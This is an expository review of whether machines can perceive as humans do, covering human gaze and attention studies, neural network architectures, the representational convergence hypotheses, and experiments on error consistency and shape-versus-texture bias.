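# Can machines perceive the world as humans do, and can human-like perception be engineered?

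## What it would mean for a machine to see as people do

Machine perception is the part of artificial intelligence that turns data from cameras, microphones and other sensors into descriptions of the world that a system can act on. The internal process that does this is the system's perceptual model, and people have one too. People keep only some of the sensory information available to them, and what they keep depends on their senses, their attention, the task at hand and the categories they have learned. Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and computer science ask whether engineered systems can select information in the same way, and whether doing so would help them cope with unfamiliar situations. Most of the evidence comes from vision. Experiments on what people and machines pick out of an image, and how they use it, do not settle the separate question of whether such a system has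 conscious experience.

### What a person keeps of a kitchen

In *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities*, Land, Mennie and Rusted (1999) filmed three people making tea in a kitchen, using a head-mounted camera that showed where their eyes pointed to within about a degree. Their eyes jumped two or three times a second, and fewer than 5% of the pauses between jumps fell on anything irrelevant to the task. While filling the kettle, one participant looked at the kettle 12 times, at the sink three times, at the kettle four more times while taking off the lid, at the taps three times and at the running water four times. The only irrelevant glance was at the sink tidy. Gaze usually reached an object about half a second before the hand began to move towards it, and left before the hand had finished.

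Much of the information in a kitchen scene is lost in the eye itself. Human eyes respond only to wavelengths of roughly 400 to 700 nanometres, so we can't see the infrared glow of a warm kettle. (Biologists call the part of the world a species can perceive its *Umwelt*.) Within that band, sharp vision depends on the fovea, a pit in the retina 1.0 to 1.5 mm wide. Its central part makes up 0.01% of the retina's area but takes up 8 to 10% of the visual cortex, according to *Patterning and Development of Photoreceptors in the Human Retina*. Detail falls off quickly away from the fovea. The young adults in *Visual acuity and stereopsis across the parafoveal and perifoveal retina* needed symbols about eight times larger at 15° from the centre of gaze than at 2.5°. The density of cones, the cells that serve daylight and colour vision, falls by only about half over that range, so some of the loss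 must arise later in visual processing. Stewart, Valsecchi and Schütz (2020), in *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision*, describe peripheral vision as closer to texture than to a blurred photograph, because it preserves overall statistics but not the shapes and positions of single objects. People also see colour in the periphery, contrary to a common belief that Tyler (2015) set out to correct in *Peripheral Color Demo*.

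Attention then selects a small part of what the eye sends. In *Vision*, Zhaoping (2025) estimates that the retina sends the brain about a megabyte per second, while a person can recognise only about 40 bits per second, enough for a short sentence. On this account, peripheral vision mainly chooses where to look next, and central vision identifies what is there. People seldom notice the loss, which psychologists call inattentional blindness, because anything they check is already sharp when they check it. Zhaoping compares this to a refrigerator light, which is on whenever someone opens the door.

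Some published ratios are much larger. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites about a billion bits per second entering the senses and about 10 in behaviour. However, the two figures measure different things. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits count only how fast a person chooses between outcomes that matter to a task, such as which key to press, and exclude variation that doesn't change the outcome. The ratio is therefore a poor estimate of how much the brain discards, though nobody doubts that it discards most of what comes in.

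Looking at the right things also takes mental effort. In *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks* (Martinez-Cedillo, Gavrila and colleagues, 2025), people making tea or a sandwich looked at irrelevant objects more often when they counted backwards in threes than when they counted in ones.

People often fail to retain a visual detail they have attended to once they no longer need it. In *What you see is what you need*, Triesch, Ballard and colleagues (2003) asked 59 people to sort virtual bricks onto conveyor belts, and in one move out of ten they changed the brick's height while the person was holding it. When height was irrelevant to the task, 88% of people never reported a change. When height decided which brick to pick up but not where to put it, 45% never reported one, even though they had used the brick's height moments earlier to choose it. When height decided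 both, the figure was 5%. Some people missed the change while their eyes were following the brick.

People lose more detail when they sort what they see into categories. They can tell apart nearly 2 million colours but can recall only about 30 colour categories, according to *NICE*, a paper on how people group colours. Wilschut and Mathôt (2022), in *Interactions Between Visual Working Memory, Attention, and Color Categories*, note that people also tend to remember a colour as more typical of its category than it was. How people group things also depends on their purpose. In *AI's vision problem*, Robbins gives the example of a coffee mug, which its owner puts wherever it fits when packing a box but next to the glasses when filling a cupboard.

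### From pixels to an answer

A digital image reaches a machine as a grid of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, holds 150,528 numbers and is equally sharp from edge to edge. A neural network multiplies and adds these numbers in successive layers. The pattern of activity an image produces in a layer is the network's representation of that image. Training adjusts the multipliers, called weights, until the final layer gives the desired output on a large set of examples.

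A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image and records how well each spot matches each grid. Early layers typically pick up edges. Later layers combine neighbouring matches, so each unit covers a progressively wider region. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) contrasts this fixed, gradual widening with the human ability to prioritise across a whole scene at once. The classic training task is ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and the network is trained only to give the right label. As Robbins points out, it can do this without learning how cats relate to elephants. It can use any cue that predicts the label, including shortcuts, which work in training but fail when conditions change. For example, a network that relies on surface texture may label a hairless cat as an elephant.

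A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 196 of them, and combines information across them using self-attention. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) describes self-attention as a table in which each cell holds the weight that one patch gives to another. With 196 patches, the table has 38,416 cells. The network uses these weights to compute a new description of each patch from all the patches. It runs several such tables side by side, called "heads", and repeats the process in each layer. Engineers train these networks on category labels, on matching pictures to captions, or without labels, for instance by hiding parts of an image and having the network fill them in.

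A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Its vision encoder, a neural network, turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. Many encoders learn to make an image's list similar to that of its own caption and different from those of other captions. The system then converts the encoder's output into tokens, the units that a language model processes, and learns to predict the next word of a text about the image. If the encoder drops a detail, the language model can only guess it. Sminchisescu (2026), in *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception*, warns that a fluent answer may be based on what is common in the training data or what sounds plausible, with little support from the scene.

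"Attention" means different things in human vision and in machine models. In human vision, attention selects which part of a scene reaches recognition. Self-attention starts from an image already sampled at uniform sharpness and sets the proportions in which its patches mix; even a patch with a tiny weight goes through every layer. The heads in a layer also work independently of one another, and none of them directs a gaze. The doctoral thesis *Exploring the role of (self-)attention in cognitive and computer vision architecture* (2023) contrasts this with people's attention, which is integrated and goal-directed. Engineers can build a system that chooses where to look, but self-attention does not provide that ability.

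### Four senses of "the same perceptual model"

Suppose a person and a network each name the object in 100 photographs of kitchens, and each gets 90 right. Their accuracy is equal, but the person may have failed on ten dim photographs and the network on ten oddly glazed mugs, with no failures in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a stricter comparison called error consistency, which measures how much two observers fail on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Adjusting for accuracy is necessary because two unrelated observers who are each right 90% of the time will both succeed or both fail on about 82 images in 100 by chance.

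Suppose the network now fails on exactly the same ten photographs as the person, so that the two have *equal errors*. Their internal organisation may still differ. The person treats a mug as similar to a water glass because both hold drinks. The network might place the mug closer to a saucepan because both have handles, and still name all three objects correctly. To compare this organisation, researchers record how similar each system's internal responses are for every pair of images, then compare the two resulting tables. *Robusto-1 Dataset* (2025) explains that this indirect method is necessary because a recording from 80 neurons cannot be subtracted from a network layer with over 1,000 units. Two systems whose tables agree have *equal similarity structure*, and the degree of agreement is their representational alignment.

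Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that this structure is only loosely tied to behaviour. Their network has two linear layers. Weights W₁ turn an input x into an internal pattern W₁x, and weights W₂ turn that pattern into the output W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, leaves the output unchanged for every possible input, so the network also makes the same errors. But the internal patterns become QW₁x, and the similarity table becomes HᵀQᵀQH instead of HᵀH, where H collects the original patterns. The table stays the same if Q only rotates or reflects the patterns, but in general it changes. As an illustration, Braun and colleagues chose weights for a network that sorts items into a hierarchy so that it solved the task while its internal patterns for the items traced the outline of an elephant.

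The same analysis shows that a network loses this freedom if it has to withstand random changes to its weights, because the task then determines its structure. Having to tolerate noisy inputs or achieve low error on new data does not have this effect. A match between a brain and a network may therefore reflect a shared need for robust wiring, beyond any similarity in their behaviour. The proofs cover linear networks, but simulations of nonlinear ones showed the same pattern.

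*Equal mechanism* requires the two systems to go through the same steps. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two computer procedures that always produce the same sorted list but by different steps. In the kitchen, one system might process each photograph in a single pass and another might piece it together from a dozen glances, yet both could place the mug beside the water glass. Similarity tables can also make systems that compute the same thing look different. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums looked less like each other than like a network that computed only simple linear features.

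These senses range from weak to strong, but meeting a stronger one does not always mean meeting the weaker ones. Braun and colleagues also show that the same internal structure can produce different outputs, so two systems with the same similarity structure may not even be equally accurate. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) appears to reach the opposite result, that representational similarity guarantees similar performance on every task derived from the input. However, it defines representational similarity as agreement on one very demanding task, reconstructing the input. Its result is about what information is available inside a system, and matching tables of pairwise similarities for a limited set of images do not guarantee similar performance.

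### Which people?

There is also no single human perceptual model for a machine to match. The Coffer illusion can be seen as rectangles or as circles. In *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of participants from the United States and Britain saw rectangles first or saw only rectangles, while 96% of Himba participants from traditional villages in Namibia saw circles first or saw only circles. Other claims that perception differs between cultures are disputed. The most famous is that people raised away from carpentered buildings do not see the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines seem unequal because of their arrowheads. Amir and Firestone (2025) argue in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* that this claim is almost certainly false. The illusion appears in other animals, and in an early study two forest peoples of India experienced it more strongly than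 the English did. The two findings are compatible because the Müller-Lyer figure produces an error about length, while both readings of the Coffer figure are correct.

Training also changes how people see. Learning to read reorganises visual cortex. Xie and Alanwar report that Russian speakers, who have two basic words for blue, are quicker to tell those two blues apart, though the advantage vanishes when they have to do a verbal task at the same time. Some differences come from the eye. Scattering random colours over a pattern makes it harder for most people to spot the one tilted element, but not for people with dichromacy, who have two working types of cone instead of three.

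Researchers can therefore ask only that a machine differ from individual people no more than those people differ from one another. They call the level of agreement between people the human ceiling, and it depends on whom they test. Two British viewers of the Coffer figure would nearly always agree, but a British viewer and a Himba villager hardly ever would, and a network fitted to the pooled answers would resemble neither. Training sets also come largely from built-up places, so a network may match city dwellers only because it was trained on similar surroundings.

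### Generalisation

A system generalises when it responds correctly to inputs that were not in its training data. This is easier when the new inputs come from the same source as the training data, as when engineers hold back part of a photograph collection for testing. Out-of-distribution inputs are unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues gave silhouettes, line drawings and objects wearing another object's texture to networks trained on ordinary photographs, and *Robusto-1 Dataset* uses driving scenes from Peru. Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the training set. Line drawings were out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet, but the training data of a current model trained on much of the web almost certainly includes thousands of them, so an old test can stop measuring out-of-distribution generalisation even if its images stay the same.

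The linear network of Braun and colleagues is a simple example of how training data can fail to determine a system's response to something new. The data fix the network's response only along the directions in which the training inputs vary. Along any other direction, the weights can take any value without adding to the training error, so two networks that perform identically on the training data can respond in entirely different ways to a new input. What the examples leave open must be determined by the architecture, the training procedure or, in a person, existing habits of selection.

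## Arguments about whether capable systems come to see alike

Each new training example or task determines a little more about a network, though never everything. Some researchers infer that networks trained on enough data about the world will represent it in much the same way, whatever their design. Since the world also shapes people's representations, machines' representations might come to resemble ours without anyone aiming for it. Others think networks agree because they are trained on similar data, chiefly photographs that people took and sentences that people wrote.

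### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for convergence. It proposes that, as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data. A vision network learns only from images and a language model only from text, but both kinds of data come from the same world. A boiling kettle, for example, can be photographed or described in a sentence. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall.

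"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect capable networks to develop similar representations. First, every task rules out the representations that can't support it. A network that only has to tell kettles from mugs can rely on spouts, but one that must also judge what is hot, what would break and what holds water has to represent far more of the scene, and fewer representations can do that. Second, two small networks may both be unable to express the best representation and learn different approximations of it, while two large ones can both reach it. Third, training favours simple solutions, more strongly in larger networks. The argument needs this third reason because a large network can also express more alternative representations, and Braun and colleagues showed that success at a task can't by itself determine which one a network learns.

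Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world. Their learner sees pairs of observations and must tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations *a* and *b* approaches, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

which measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would produce. Suppose a kettle and a mug each appear in 10% of moments and appear together in 4%. Chance would put them together in 1%, so their similarity is log 4. Now suppose that every event has exactly one image and one caption, and that no two events share either. The captions then occur together exactly as often as the images do, and a learner that reads only captions also arrives at log 4.

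Real captions don't match images one to one. Huh and colleagues accept that no sentence conveys a total solar eclipse and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker version of their hypothesis, in which two representations can align only as far as their inputs share information. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models. Huh and colleagues also exempt systems built for one narrow purpose, which may do better with shortcuts.

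Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that solved more of 19 test tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also matched vision networks more closely, although the language models had learned from text alone. The colour results bear most directly on human perception. Huh and colleagues analysed which colours occur together in images and which colour words occur together in text, and both analyses roughly reproduced the arrangement that people perceive, with similar colours close together.

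### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis makes a related claim about concepts. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth proposes that most of the physical world is like this, so a short summary of a thing contains nearly all the information about it that is relevant to things far away. He also proposes that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that many kinds of mind will learn them. A machine would then learn the concept of a tree even if nobody had labelled one, because trees can be summarised in this way. The idea attracts safety researchers because, if true, it would make it much easier to specify what people want from a machine.

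Readers of Wentworth's essay objected that people don't agree on concepts even though their brains are nearly identical. Some ancient cultures had no zero. Traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars, and Western anthropologists struggled to understand what they meant. Wentworth replied that needs affect which abstractions a mind uses, so people on an equatorial island may never form the concept of snow. He claims that abstractions are separate, with no continuous range between them. In his view, two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow won't have slightly different versions of it, and this is how a person can learn a word from a few examples.

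The hypothesis therefore allows a machine to lack some of our concepts and to have others that we lack, but it rules out concepts that almost match ours. That seems more plausible for snow than for the boundary between a cup and a mug. One reader similarly suggested that the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, while the concept of justice probably also depends on human social instincts. The hypothesis can be right even if the current mathematics is wrong. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical summary of Wentworth's programme, treats the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions separately from his formal account of what an abstraction is.

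### The Umwelt representation hypothesis

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, offer a different explanation of the same agreement. They argue that a system's representations depend on its Umwelt, which they take to include what it can sense, understand and act on. Its surroundings, sense organs, limbs, goals and energy supply constrain its Umwelt. Two systems align only where these constraints overlap, so some systems should share some representations. A network that sorts dog breeds and one that finds tumours pick out different features, and neither is a worse model of the world.

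On this account, discarding information can be an advantage. Bosch and colleagues point out that a brain that processed the whole visual field as sharply as the fovea would need to be about ten times larger. An animal that sees what may be a predator rushing towards it does better with a fast, coarse picture than a slow, detailed one.

The two hypotheses disagree about why systems represent the world differently. If there is one best representation, then whatever a system doesn't share with other good systems should be error or noise. Bosch and colleagues reply that the differences are too orderly to be either. The Bogong moth has visual neurons that work as a star compass, and mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor, while people have three. People also differ from one another. For example, childhood experience with Pokémon can produce a brain region that responds to them. Standard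 vision networks also differ from people in consistent ways, such as relying more on texture than on shape.

One explanation for the agreement among networks is that the sample of networks is narrow. Engineers train vision networks on photographs that people chose to take, often with categories that people named, and use designs partly inspired by the brain. On this view, the networks all have a human-centred Umwelt as a result, so their resemblance to one another and to us is unsurprising.

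The animal examples are weaker evidence than they look, though, because Huh and colleagues already accept that systems with different information can't converge. A moth's star compass doesn't contradict their view if people don't receive the signal. Cases where two systems receive the same information but keep different parts of it are stronger evidence. In the brick-sorting experiment by Triesch and colleagues, the bricks looked the same, but what people noticed about them depended on the rule they were following. Bosch and colleagues, for their part, accept that some representations may be universal, since sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle. The two sides still disagree about how far reality, rather than the system's purposes, determines a representation once the system has enough information.

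### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers usually test for convergence between a vision network and a language model by giving the first a set of photographs and the second their captions. For each item, they list the *k* most similar items according to each network and count how many appear on both lists. Here is an invented example with six kitchen items and *k* = 2.

| Item | Nearest two by photograph | Nearest two by caption | Shared |
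|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | saucepan, kettle | glass, kettle | 1 |
| Glass | mug, kettle | mug, kettle | 2 |
| Saucepan | mug, kettle | kettle, spoon | 1 |
| Kettle | saucepan, mug | mug, glass | 1 |
| Fork | spoon, saucepan | spoon, glass | 1 |
| Spoon | fork, saucepan | fork, mug | 1 |

The networks share 7 of 12 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.583. That is less agreement than it seems, because choosing each item's two neighbours at random from the other five items would give an overlap of 0.4 on average. In general, the chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* items with *k* neighbours each.

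Huh and colleagues compared the ten nearest neighbours of each photograph with those of its caption, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Their best score was 0.16, meaning that a photograph and its caption shared between one and two of their ten neighbours on average. This is far above the chance score of about 0.01 but far below full agreement. They left open whether the shortfall was noise or a real difference.

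### What survives a correction for chance

Other measures compare the whole table of similarities, including how far the mug is from the fork. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that these global measures can rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of values in each representation. When representations are wide compared with the number of images, unrelated ones look similar by chance. The other cause is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper pair has many more chances of an accidental match.

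They correct the score by shuffling the captions, so that the photograph of the mug might go with the caption for the fork, and repeating the analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They then rescale the real score so that this threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1. If the threshold for the kitchen example were 0.5, the overlap of 0.583 would become (0.583 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.17.

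Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how closely alignment followed the language model's ability. For centred kernel alignment, a standard global measure, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items they place near each other, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's pupil. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since two systems with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours, but not the reverse.

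*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) pointed out that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while the global measures cover the whole set and depend on distances or similar quantities. The researchers therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that joins all the images into one tree, then counted the links shared by each pair of networks' trees. After the same correction for chance, this overlap also rose with model size and was above chance for all 204 pairs.

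Next they gave less credit to a shared link if the two networks disagreed about its length. Under the mildest rule, a 10% disagreement reduced a link's credit by about 9%, and the tree measure kept 83% of its original value. It kept 35% under a rule ten times stricter and 5.5% under one a hundred times stricter. The local measure fell at nearly the same rate. A stricter rule necessarily lowers the scores, but the rise with model size also flattened, which was not inevitable. You and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart they are.

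I find their conclusion about distances more convincing than the one about global structure. A tree of this kind links every image to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are nearest-neighbour links. Although the tree connects the whole set, it would show considerable agreement even if two networks shared only local structure. This may partly explain why the two measures ranked model pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

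How close an image's nearest neighbours are depends on the number of images in the set. In a set of 1,024, the ten nearest make up about 1% of the set, and some may be included only because nothing closer was available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) still compared the ten nearest neighbours but enlarged the set to 15 million images. The overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger set, the two can choose different but reasonable neighbours. Given a photograph of a car, for instance, a vision network can find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

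*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the fall to the size of the set, because adding images while *k* stays fixed shrinks the neighbourhood around each item. Koepke and colleagues would agree that this makes the test stricter, since the overlap held steady when they let the neighbourhood grow to 1% of the larger set. But the overlap between networks that work with the same kind of data stayed stable as the set grew, even with *k* fixed, so the stricter test can be passed. Vision and language models seem to agree on broad categories but to arrange the items within them differently. Wentworth could point to the shared categories, and Bosch and colleagues to the different arrangements.

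Koepke and colleagues also found that the rise in alignment levels off for recent language models. In November, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this plateau to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general ability and alignment was 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 when the researchers cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so clear content seems to matter more than length. Alignment didn't rise with ability at mathematics problems, which depend less on knowledge of the visible world.

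With good captions, the overlap between vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues used sets of 1,024 images, so their result restores the trend for coarse agreement, but the fine-grained gap that Koepke and colleagues found remains. An overlap of 0.5 also means that even two good vision networks share only about half of their nearest neighbours.

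Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why different networks might place the same objects close together but at different distances. In their model, every object has a short list of attributes that is the same for all networks. A mug might be ceramic, have a handle and hold drinks. Each network gives these attributes its own weights and adds some noise. Two objects with many attributes in common will be close together in any good network, but how close depends on the weights. The noise should be smaller for things that appear more often in a network's training data, and Bangachev and colleagues found that language models' representations are more alike for common words than for rare ones. But their model doesn't explain where the list of attributes comes from. It might come from the world, as Huh and colleagues would say,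 or from what human photographers and writers find worth recording.

### Predictions about scale, bodies and lasting gaps

If Huh and colleagues are right, larger networks with more varied training should keep becoming more alike. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that larger, more broadly trained and multimodal models should also match human brain recordings better. Gröger and colleagues would expect models to keep agreeing about which items are neighbours, but not necessarily about the distances between them. On Wentworth's view, a larger system may add concepts that people lack, but any that it shares with us should match ours cleanly.

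Bosch and colleagues expect systematic differences to remain as models scale up, because a bee with a bigger brain and more data would still not have human representations. They also consider a model large enough to contain every Umwelt. They predict that it would need a way to select what matters for the purpose at hand, and that only parts of it would resemble any one kind of creature.

Their point exposes a gap in the argument from convergence to human-like perception. The Platonic hypothesis is about convergence on reality, but people select only a small part of reality. A network that modelled the kitchen more and more completely would include the kettle's infrared glow and the exact height of every brick. It might become more like us while learning the basics and then less like us as it learned more. So even if the hypothesis is true, the best machines may not select what people select.

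On both accounts, giving a machine a body and additional senses like ours should make its perception more human-like. Huh and colleagues think another sensor supplies more information about the same world. They accept that touch conveys shape and not colour, but they expect representations from different senses to be easy to connect. They cite children born blind who gained sight and soon learned to match what they saw to what they had felt. Bosch and colleagues think a body adds constraints, which could make a system's perception more or less like ours. A humanoid robot that became more human-like would therefore fit either account. A better test would be a machine with echolocation, wheels and goals unlike ours, trained on a wide range of tasks. Huh and colleagues should expect it to represent the objects that both it and people can detect much as people do, whereas Bosch and colleagues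 should expect it to group them by what matters to a machine on wheels.

These accounts also disagree about which gaps should last. According to Huh and colleagues, lasting gaps come from missing information, limited capacity or narrow training, and engineers could close many of them with better data and larger models. According to Bosch and colleagues, gaps should also last wherever goals, bodies or energy budgets differ, even between systems with the same information, and closing those would require changing the machine's purpose or design. Wentworth's hypothesis suggests that few gaps should last in how systems represent physical objects, but it allows for more differences in concepts that depend on human needs.

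### What theory cannot settle

Arguments of this kind cannot show whether networks agree because of the world or because of the human choices in their training data. Nearly all the networks compared learned from both. Separating the two influences would require networks with senses and tasks unlike ours, trained on data that no person selected. Bosch and colleagues call for this wider sampling.

Similarity scores also don't establish what a representation is about. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) describe a state that dogs normally trigger but that a horse in poor light triggers too. The state might stand for dogs, for dogs in good conditions, or for anything that looks like a dog from the current viewpoint, and its correlation with dogs isn't enough to determine which. To find out, they look at how the rest of the system uses the state and how that use contributes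 to success or failure at a task. Without such an account, they argue, the alignment scores are compatible with the modest claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

Theory also gives no threshold above which two systems count as seeing alike. An overlap of 0.3 might be enough to sort a photograph into a broad category but far too low to tell two similar mugs apart. Systems with matching similarity tables can still give different answers, so researchers also have to show people and machines the same pictures and compare their errors.

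## Experiments on recognising objects

The most direct way to compare how people and machines fail is to have both name the objects in the same pictures. Researchers make photographs of everyday objects harder to recognise, for example by blurring them, lowering the contrast, adding noise, blacking out everything inside the object's outline, or giving one object the surface of another. People usually see each picture briefly and choose from a short list, often of 16 categories such as bear, bottle, chair and truck.

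Researchers get answers from each type of model differently. A network trained on ImageNet assigns a score to each of its 1,000 labels, and researchers translate those labels into the categories on the list. A vision-language model receives the list in its instructions and generates a text answer. A vision encoder outputs only numbers, so researchers add a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on example pictures to match those numbers to categories. A probe can detect information in a network that the network's own labels don't reflect.

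### Scoring shared errors

Error consistency corrects for how often two observers would agree by luck. Suppose observers A and B name fractions *p*_A and *p*_B of the pictures correctly. If their errors are unrelated, the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong should be

*c*_exp = *p*_A *p*_B + (1 − *p*_A)(1 − *p*_B).

If they in fact agree on a share *c*_obs, their error consistency is

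κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

Suppose two observers each name 80 of 100 photographs correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68. If both are actually right on 72 and both wrong on 12, they agree on 84, and their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. They share 12 of each observer's 20 errors, three times as many as expected by chance.

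*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) relates the score to the probability that one observer copies the other. For two equally accurate observers, the score equals that probability. If B copied A on half of the photographs and answered independently on the rest, they would agree on all of the first half and 68% of the second, giving 84% agreement overall and a score of 0.5.

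The measure counts pictures that both observers get right as well as those both get wrong. Geirhos and colleagues named it after the errors because people and networks are usually right, so their mistakes reveal most about how they differ. However, a large difference in accuracy limits the score. If a person is right on 72% of pictures and a machine on 85%, one must be right and the other wrong on at least 13%, and their score can't exceed about 0.62. A machine that made no errors would score 0 against any person who made some.

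With few errors to compare, the scores are also uncertain. Researchers published them without confidence intervals until Klein and colleagues worked out how to calculate the intervals. The general difference between people and machines held up, but many reported differences between networks were not statistically significant.

### From texture bias to better accuracy

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, laid the surface of one object over the silhouette of another and showed 40 such images to VGG-19, a convolutional network. Its top label matched the shape for only 5 of them, and the label for the shape ranked 209th on average. Experiments like this soon cast doubt on the view that networks recognise objects by their shape, as people do. Many researchers had at first held that view, according to *Are Deep Neural Networks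 Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023).

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) found that networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and worse still on outlines. But the networks had learned from photographs, so they might have failed only because such pictures were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore made more natural-looking images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. They counted only answers that named one of the two objects. An observer's *shape bias* is the share of those answers that matched the shape. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for the network AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 17.2% for VGG-16.

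In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues compared later networks with people on distorted pictures, using 85,120 human trials. The networks had come closer to human accuracy, but they still made mistakes on different images than people did.

### Problems with the shape-against-texture images

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the 1,280 images in the standard set, which combine one object's shape with another's texture, don't clearly show either object. Software made these images by transferring the surface of one picture to another, without controlling how strongly each would come through. In one image, an elephant's skin makes the shape of a keyboard unrecognisable. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures in this set and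 in one of their own. In the standard set, agreement between people, corrected for chance, was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture.

Part of the human shape bias of 95.9% may come from unclear textures, since people can hardly choose a texture that they can't identify. The networks often followed texture in the same images, so people and networks did respond differently. But the size of that difference may depend as much on the images as on the people or networks.

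Shape bias is also a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well an observer recognises anything. A network whose answers match the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% scores 80%, the same as one whose answers match them in 80% and 20%. A network's shape bias can rise because it has become worse at recognising textures.

The usual scoring also ignores most of a network's labels. If the network's first choice is "rabbit" but the list contains only cat and dog, researchers record whichever of those two it ranks higher. Kim and colleagues found that, when limited to the list, convolutional networks named the shape in 20% of the standard images and the texture in 30%. With all their labels available, the figures were 4% and 21%. By my arithmetic, shape's share of the answers that matched either shape or texture drops from 40% to 16%, so the restricted list understated the networks' bias towards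 texture.

Kim and colleagues propose showing shape and texture in separate images, using categories that people recognise easily from one or the other. On their test, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old images, in which shape and texture conflict. The new test is a better measure of whether a network can use each cue, but a weaker measure of which one it follows when they conflict, because its images don't put them in conflict. Kim and colleagues also judged their test partly by whether each training method had the effect they expected. Some of those expectations are disputed, which makes this evidence less convincing. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, agrees that differences in method explain much of the conflict between studies, but maintains that a bias towards texture is built into convolutional networks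 and that more data won't remove it.

### Putting distortions on a common scale

Researchers have also struggled to compare one kind of distortion with another. A given amount of blur is not obviously easier or harder than a given amount of noise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used human accuracy as a common scale for 14 sets of images from the 2021 study. They converted each accuracy *a* to its logit, ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)], which spreads out values close to 100%. The score for a distortion is then

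(mean logit with the distortion − mean logit without it) / standard deviation without it.

The mean logit on undistorted pictures was 2.14 (about 89% correct), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion, whether blur or noise, that reduced people's accuracy to 75% would therefore score about −3.7.

The scores fell into four groups. People found some pictures about as easy as undistorted ones, some moderately hard and some very hard, and could only guess at the rest. Xu and colleagues excluded this last group when they compared models, because agreement means little when nobody can see what is in the picture.

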